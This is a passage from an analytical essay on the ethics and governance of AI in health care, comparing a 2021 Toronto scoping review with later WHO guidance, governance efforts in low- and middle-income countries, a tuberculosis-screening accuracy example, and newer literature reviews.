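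WHO's *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence for Health* is more specific than the 2021 review about what governments should do. Its recommendations include investing in public computing power and datasets, which developers could use if they agreed to follow ethical principles. A low-income country may not be able to afford this without foreign help. Malpani, Reis and colleagues list Jennifer Gibson, one of the Toronto authors, among the contributors in *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health*. The current version is dated 25 March 2025.

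In its latest report on the subject, from September 2026, WHO (2026) advises ethics committees, funders, regulators and others on how to review and oversee health studies that involve AI. This could help with what Couture and colleagues describe as "ethics dumping", in which researchers go to countries with weaker oversight to do work that their own ethics committees would reject.

None of this amounts to the global governance that Murphy and colleagues wanted. The 2021 guidance is only advice. *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health*, the 2022 edition from the United Nations telecommunications agency (ITU), expressly excludes mandatory provisions. Individual governments and blocs have made binding rules, such as India's 2023 data protection law and the European Union's 2024 AI Act. The closest thing to a global body is the Global Initiative on AI for Health. In *Global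 Initiative on AI for Health (GI-AI4H)*, Muralidharan, Ng and colleagues describe it as a WHO effort to harmonise standards, with practical work especially in LMICs. Its third meeting took place in Hangzhou, China, in September 2026.

Guidance may also do little to change what researchers write. Ihaddouchen and colleagues found that papers discussed an average of two of WHO's six principles in depth both before and after the 2021 guidance.

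### AI in use in poorer countries

Many health AI projects in LMICs have not grown beyond trials. Nkosi (2026), in *Governments must fund data, standards and governance before scaling AI*, reports on a meeting that two aid organisations, Living Goods and CARE, held during the 2026 World Health Assembly. Participants said community health projects remain isolated pilots because of poor data, incomplete regulation and digital systems that can't exchange information.

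Some governments and regional bodies are working on these problems. Neupane and Mishra described Ghana as lacking a formal AI policy. By October 2026, its health ministry was revising the national digital health strategy to include AI, according to WHO Regional Office for Africa's *WHO and UNDP support Ghana to integrate artificial intelligence* (2026). The Pan American Health Organization developed the *AI-GUARD Tool* with the Inter-American Development Bank. Health organisations in the Americas can use it to check a system's risks, biases and human oversight before adopting the system. The tool is closer to workable regulation than a list of principles is, but an organisation that assesses its own project has an interest in approving it.

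Ethics research specific to LMICs is appearing too. *AI ethics in Indian healthcare*, by Joshi, Baisil and colleagues (2026), all based in India, reviews guidelines on privacy and data security. Alzyood (2026) addresses both of the original gaps in *A responsible AI framework for infection surveillance in low-resource settings*. Alzyood argues that fair access, control of data and evidence that a system works locally should be in place before a country adopts AI to track infections. That paper is a commentary that draws on existing literature, and neither paper follows a working system to see whom it helps or harms.

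An example from India shows why such studies are needed. The program qXR looks for signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays. In a study that Shahid and colleagues cite, it detected 71% of confirmed cases and correctly cleared 80% of people without the disease. About 34% of the patients had tuberculosis. Among 1,000 such patients, the program would miss about 99 of the 340 cases and wrongly flag about 132 of the 660 people without the disease.

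Now suppose a health department used it with the same accuracy to screen 1,000 people in a town where only 1% had the disease. It would find seven of the ten cases and wrongly flag 198 people. Someone would have to pay for 205 follow-up tests, and some of the people flagged might lose wages or face stigma while they waited for results. Whether the screening is worth it depends on local costs, the treatment available and what the townspeople would accept, and the accuracy figures don't measure any of these.

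## How has the review been cited, and do other reviews agree with it?

Scinapse, an academic search engine, listed 270 citations of the review on 29 April 2026, or about one a week since publication. Other indexes will give different totals because they cover different journals, books and preprints. The total doesn't show whether the citing writers relied on the findings or mentioned them in passing.

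### How later writers use it

Some writers cite the review as evidence that researchers neglect poorer countries. Chakraborty and Karhade (2024), in *Global AI Governance in Healthcare*, compared 25 laws, policies and guidance documents from 14 jurisdictions with WHO's principles for AI in health. They cite the review to show the lack of research on low- and middle-income countries (LMICs) and public health, and they chose their jurisdictions with that gap in mind. Five of the 14 are LMICs: Brazil, China, Egypt, India and Rwanda.

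Chakraborty and Karhade describe the gap in the present tense and don't mention that the database search had ended six years earlier. By 2024 their statement was about half right. Work on LMICs was still scarce, but the 243 articles on population health that Couture and colleagues later reviewed had all been published by the end of 2021. Murphy and colleagues had encouraged this reading to some extent by writing in their limitations section that related articles had appeared since their search and that few of these seemed to discuss LMICs or public health. They based that impression on a handful of papers, not a second search, so anyone who cites the gap should give the date of the original search.

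Couture and colleagues cite the review mainly on the accidental disclosure of sensitive data, openness about how organisations collect and share data, and black boxes. They also name it among the earlier reviews that their own results "resonate with". This agreement is not fully independent, because the Toronto review was one of the sources for those results. But it was one of hundreds, and leaving it out would probably have changed little.

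Other researchers treat the review as earlier work to build on. Ratti, Morrison and Jakab (2025), in *Ethical and social considerations of applying artificial intelligence in healthcare*, list it among several similar reviews. Because such reviews had already covered the earlier years, they limited their own broad search to articles published between 2021 and August 2023, and included 164. For the longer history, they analysed 20 earlier systematic and scoping reviews, including one on AI and health equity in cancer care that Upshur co-wrote. This plan was sensible, although the Toronto review does not cover 2019 or 2020. The field now has enough reviews to make a review of reviews practical, and *Ethical Conundrums in the Application of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Healthcare* is another example.

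### Do other reviews find the same concerns?

Murphy and colleagues compared their four themes with two earlier reviews. By their account, a 2020 review of AI in healthcare by Morley and colleagues also found concerns about trust, bias and "traceability", which Murphy's team equates with accountability. Morley's team had deliberately left out privacy and security, so Murphy's team used a 2016 review by Stahl and colleagues for those topics. Privacy was a major finding of that review, but it also covered computing technologies other than AI. The two reviews support all four themes only when taken together.

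The Toronto team also points out that the same concerns come up in policing, transport, the military and journalism. This makes the agreement between reviews less impressive, because almost any review of AI ethics would probably find concerns about privacy and bias. The order of the concerns and what has changed since 2018 are more informative.

*The evolving literature on the ethics of artificial intelligence for healthcare* (Wang, Federman and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 309 sources published from 2020 to 2024. *Ethics of AI in healthcare* (Gorelik, Li and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 227 articles that discussed the consequences of AI for patients.

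| Review | Period covered | Sources | Leading concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murphy and colleagues | Up to 2018 | 103 | Privacy, trust, accountability, bias (not ranked) |
| Ratti and colleagues, recent articles | 2021 to August 2023 | 164 | Bias and fairness, privacy, trust |
| Gorelik and colleagues | Up to February 2024 | 227 | Privacy (47.1%), transparency (41.0%), bias (35.2%) |
| Wang and colleagues | 2020 to 2024 | 309 | Bias (62.5%), justice (56.6%), transparency (55.0%) |

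Privacy and bias have clearly persisted as concerns. Wang and colleagues found that fewer than half of their sources addressed privacy, and suggest that researchers pay it more attention. But privacy ranked first in the review by Gorelik and colleagues with 47%, so a share below half is not a sign of neglect. The ranking depends a good deal on how each team defined its categories.

Of the four themes, trust is the one on which the reviews differ most. Ratti and colleagues found it among the three most commonly named concerns, whereas Gorelik and colleagues applied their trust label to only 8% of articles. Wang and colleagues discuss lack of trust largely as an obstacle to adopting AI. These teams probably read much of the same literature, and their results may differ because some treated distrust as an ethical problem in itself and others treated it as a result of other problems, such as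 secrecy and poor accuracy.

Most of the concerns about transparency were already in the review by Murphy and colleagues, which reported the same complaints about black boxes and company secrecy under accountability, trust and diagnostics. Coverage of justice has changed more. Over half of the sources in the review by Wang and colleagues addressed justice, usually meaning fair access to the benefits of AI, while Murphy and colleagues had found little about equity. Nobody can measure the increase, because Murphy and colleagues did not count how many records discussed each theme.

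Writers have also paid more attention to conflicts between values. The Toronto team stressed that the four concerns reinforce one another, while Ratti and colleagues found many articles about trade-offs, most often between a system's accuracy and how well people can understand it. One of their examples is an app that collects sensitive data on healthy children. Each child loses some privacy, but children as a group could benefit, because doctors often lack the data to set children's doses and have to base them on adult ones. Even people who agree that privacy matters would still have to decide how much risk to one child is acceptable for the sake of others.

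Some issues affecting patients still get little attention. Of the 309 sources that Wang and colleagues analysed, 25 (8.1%) discussed disclosing results to patients, a category that included telling them about AI's part in a decision. About a quarter considered whether patients would accept AI, and 29% discussed legal liability.

Governance has not taken up a steadily larger share of the literature either. Wang and colleagues report a general decline in the share of sources on legal or policy questions, but in their yearly figures it rose from 70% in 2020 to 82% in 2022 before falling to 68% in 2024. The number of such sources was highest in 2024, so the subject was still growing, but more slowly than the literature as a whole.

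Murphy and colleagues warned that ethicists who don't consult the people affected will be left debating hypothetical cases, and this criticism is still fair. Wang and colleagues class about a third of their 309 sources as empirical, but more than half of those are reviews of other publications, so at most 44 (14%) gathered new evidence through interviews, surveys or other methods. The share is also 14% among the recent articles that Ratti and colleagues examined. Nearly half of Wang and colleagues' sources assessed hypothetical tools, and only 27% assessed tools in use.

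The share of first authors based in the United States has hardly changed, from 41% in the Toronto records to 40% in the articles that Gorelik and colleagues included.

### Are general themes still useful?

People usually approach AI ethics by starting from a short list of principles, commonly beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (avoiding harm), respect for autonomy, justice and explainability. Ratti and colleagues argue that such principles don't help the people who design or use a particular medical tool.

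They began their own analysis of recent articles with a list of themes much like these principles, and recorded 114 entries that did not obviously fit. Some only added detail to a familiar theme, but others needed new categories. The new categories included doctors losing their skills, the environmental cost of AI, its price, and the possibility that digital models could spare laboratory animals. Other problems are specific to one branch of medicine. Reviewers in dentistry, for example, wanted more discussion of 3D imaging, which hardly matters in mental health.

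Part of this objection doesn't apply to the Toronto review. Murphy and colleagues took their themes from the texts instead of starting with a list of principles. They also reported separately on care robots, diagnostics and precision medicine, so the paper is more specific than its four headings.

The complaint about usefulness does apply. A hospital choosing a program to read X-rays learns little from hearing that bias is a concern. It needs to know which patients the developers tested the program on, how accurate the program was for each group, and whether the hospital's own patients are similar. The four themes could prompt these questions, but the answers have to come from studies of the program.

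The evidence that the field has split into specialties is weaker than Ratti and colleagues suggest. In their table, 100 of the 164 recent articles are about medicine in general or have no specified field. Their text gives this number as 78, which is still almost half. Some of the categories they present as new also appeared in earlier work. They describe "care" as a typically neglected notion in AI ethics, but it was central to the dispute about care robots, the subject of the largest group of records in the Toronto review. They had excluded articles mainly about medical robots, which may be why the subject looked new to them.

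Gorelik and colleagues reach almost the opposite conclusion. They found that every ethical concern in their 227 articles fitted at least one of the four principles of biomedical ethics that Tom Beauchamp and James Childress set out in 1979. These are the five principles above without explainability. However, the team began its coding with those four principles, which are broad enough to cover almost any concern, so this result was very likely.

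The two teams even classify privacy differently. Gorelik and colleagues put it under non-maleficence because leaked data can harm patients, while Ratti and colleagues connect it with respect for autonomy. Both choices are reasonable, but a software designer could not use either to decide how long to keep a patient's records.

Gorelik and colleagues make a better case when they compare the medical principles with general lists of principles for "responsible AI". Those lists did not include the doctor-patient relationship, or empathy and dignity in care, so a hospital that took its checklist from the technology industry could miss them. Broad principles are useful here for checking that nothing important has been left out.

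Broad reviews like the Toronto one can also show where work is missing. Someone who reviews only the ethics of AI in dentistry can't discover that little has been written about public health. Comparing fields can show where a solution might already exist. One of the 20 reviews that Ratti and colleagues analysed found no accountability framework for AI in public health, although people had written about accountability at length in other fields. Public health officials could start from that work.

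So the strong case for specific studies doesn't count against broad reviews. The two teams also want similar research. Murphy and colleagues asked for the views of people who use AI or are affected by it, and Ratti and colleagues want studies of medical AI in real use, including reports of failed attempts to make it responsible.

### What the 2018 cut-off left out

The largest omission is generative AI, which produces new text, images or other material on request. ChatGPT, the chatbot that made it widely known, came out in November 2022, more than four years after the Toronto search. Enough has since been written on the subject for a separate scoping review, *Generative artificial intelligence and ethical considerations in health care* (Ning, Teixayavong and colleagues, 2024), which includes an ethics checklist.

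Some of the articles that Gorelik and colleagues reviewed describe problems with chatbots, which can make up information and present it as fact. People may also tell chatbots private details, and may not realise that they are talking to a machine.

The four themes cover only part of this. Private details in a chat raise a familiar privacy problem. False information fits less well, because an invented answer need not be biased against anyone. It is a failure of accuracy, which is not one of the four themes. In the review by Wang and colleagues, however, 52% of the sources discussed accuracy or reliability. Accountability also changes, because someone at home who asks a chatbot about chest pain may have no clinician to hold responsible.

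The Toronto search also came before COVID-19. Couture and colleagues, whose search ended in 2021, note that the pandemic made digital contact tracing and remote monitoring of patients much more common. They say older reviews also miss the European Union's AI Act and the carbon emissions from training large models. They suggest updating such reviews every two or three years. On that schedule, the Toronto review would have had at least two updates by now.

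More recent reviews have also become dated. Ratti and colleagues found only three recent articles specifically about chatbots and other conversational tools. Gorelik and colleagues considered AI only as a partner to human activity and oversight, so they left out systems that act alone. Wang and colleagues searched the literature up to December 2024, later than the others, but still list the human-like aspects of generative AI among the least discussed topics.

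The older review does, however, cover care robots better than most of the newer ones. More than 40% of the records in its sample discussed them. Ratti and colleagues excluded articles mainly about robots, partly to keep the number of papers manageable and partly because a robot's physical presence raises further issues. Wang and colleagues sorted AI tools by clinical purpose, such as diagnosis or treatment, which would hide most care robots. The scarcity of robots in these newer reviews therefore doesn't show that ethicists have lost interest in them or settled the arguments about isolation and deception.
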